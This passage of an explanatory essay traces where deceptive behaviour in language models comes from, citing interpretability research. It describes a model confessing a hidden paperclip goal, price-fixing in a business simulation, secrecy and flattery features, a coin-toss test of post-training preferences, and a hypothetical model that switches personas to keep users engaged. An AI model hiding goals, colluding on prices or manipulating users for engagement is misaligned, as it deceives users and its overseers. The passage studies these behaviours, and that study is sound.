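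The story pattern is the easiest part to trace to text. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by confessing that it wanted to make paperclips. An AI that destroys the world to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and it is very hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that goal. The model took the plot from human writing, although no human has ever had that motive. Price-fixing is harder to trace to text with certainty, because a system that had never read about cartels might still discover that they are profitable.

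The concepts also seem to come largely from pretraining. Besides the emotion directions, Marks and colleagues mention features for secrecy, sarcasm and flattery that respond to people who show those traits in pretraining text. When researchers activated these features artificially, the assistant showed the same traits. So the network uses one representation of secrecy both to model a secretive person in a story and to produce secretive conduct. This links the model's behavior to human behavior, but it doesn't show that people represent secrecy the same way.

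Much less is known about the origin of planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line, which shows that a language model can plan a few words ahead, and the chess puzzles suggest that further training can add abilities of this kind. None of these experiments tracked when in training the planning of a deception appeared. A model could follow a plan found in text, assemble one from familiar steps, or search for one using a method created by reinforcement learning, and the resulting messages might be identical.

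Motive is harder still, partly because it can come from many places. In the business simulation it came from the instructions, and in other cases it comes from post-training. Marks and colleagues had models complete a user's message about a coin toss in which heads meant a harmless probability exercise and tails meant helping to harm a city's population. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, its base model usually divided its predictions about evenly. The preference therefore arose in post-training, and it affected the outcome even though the model was writing the user's words.

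A language model might have a drive that belongs to none of the characters it plays. Marks and colleagues imagine that developers reward a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch to whichever character holds a particular user's attention, perhaps a flatterer for one and a provocateur for another. Neither character would want to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole would reliably do it. The motive would lie in the mechanism that chooses between the characters, so studying their psychology would not reveal it.
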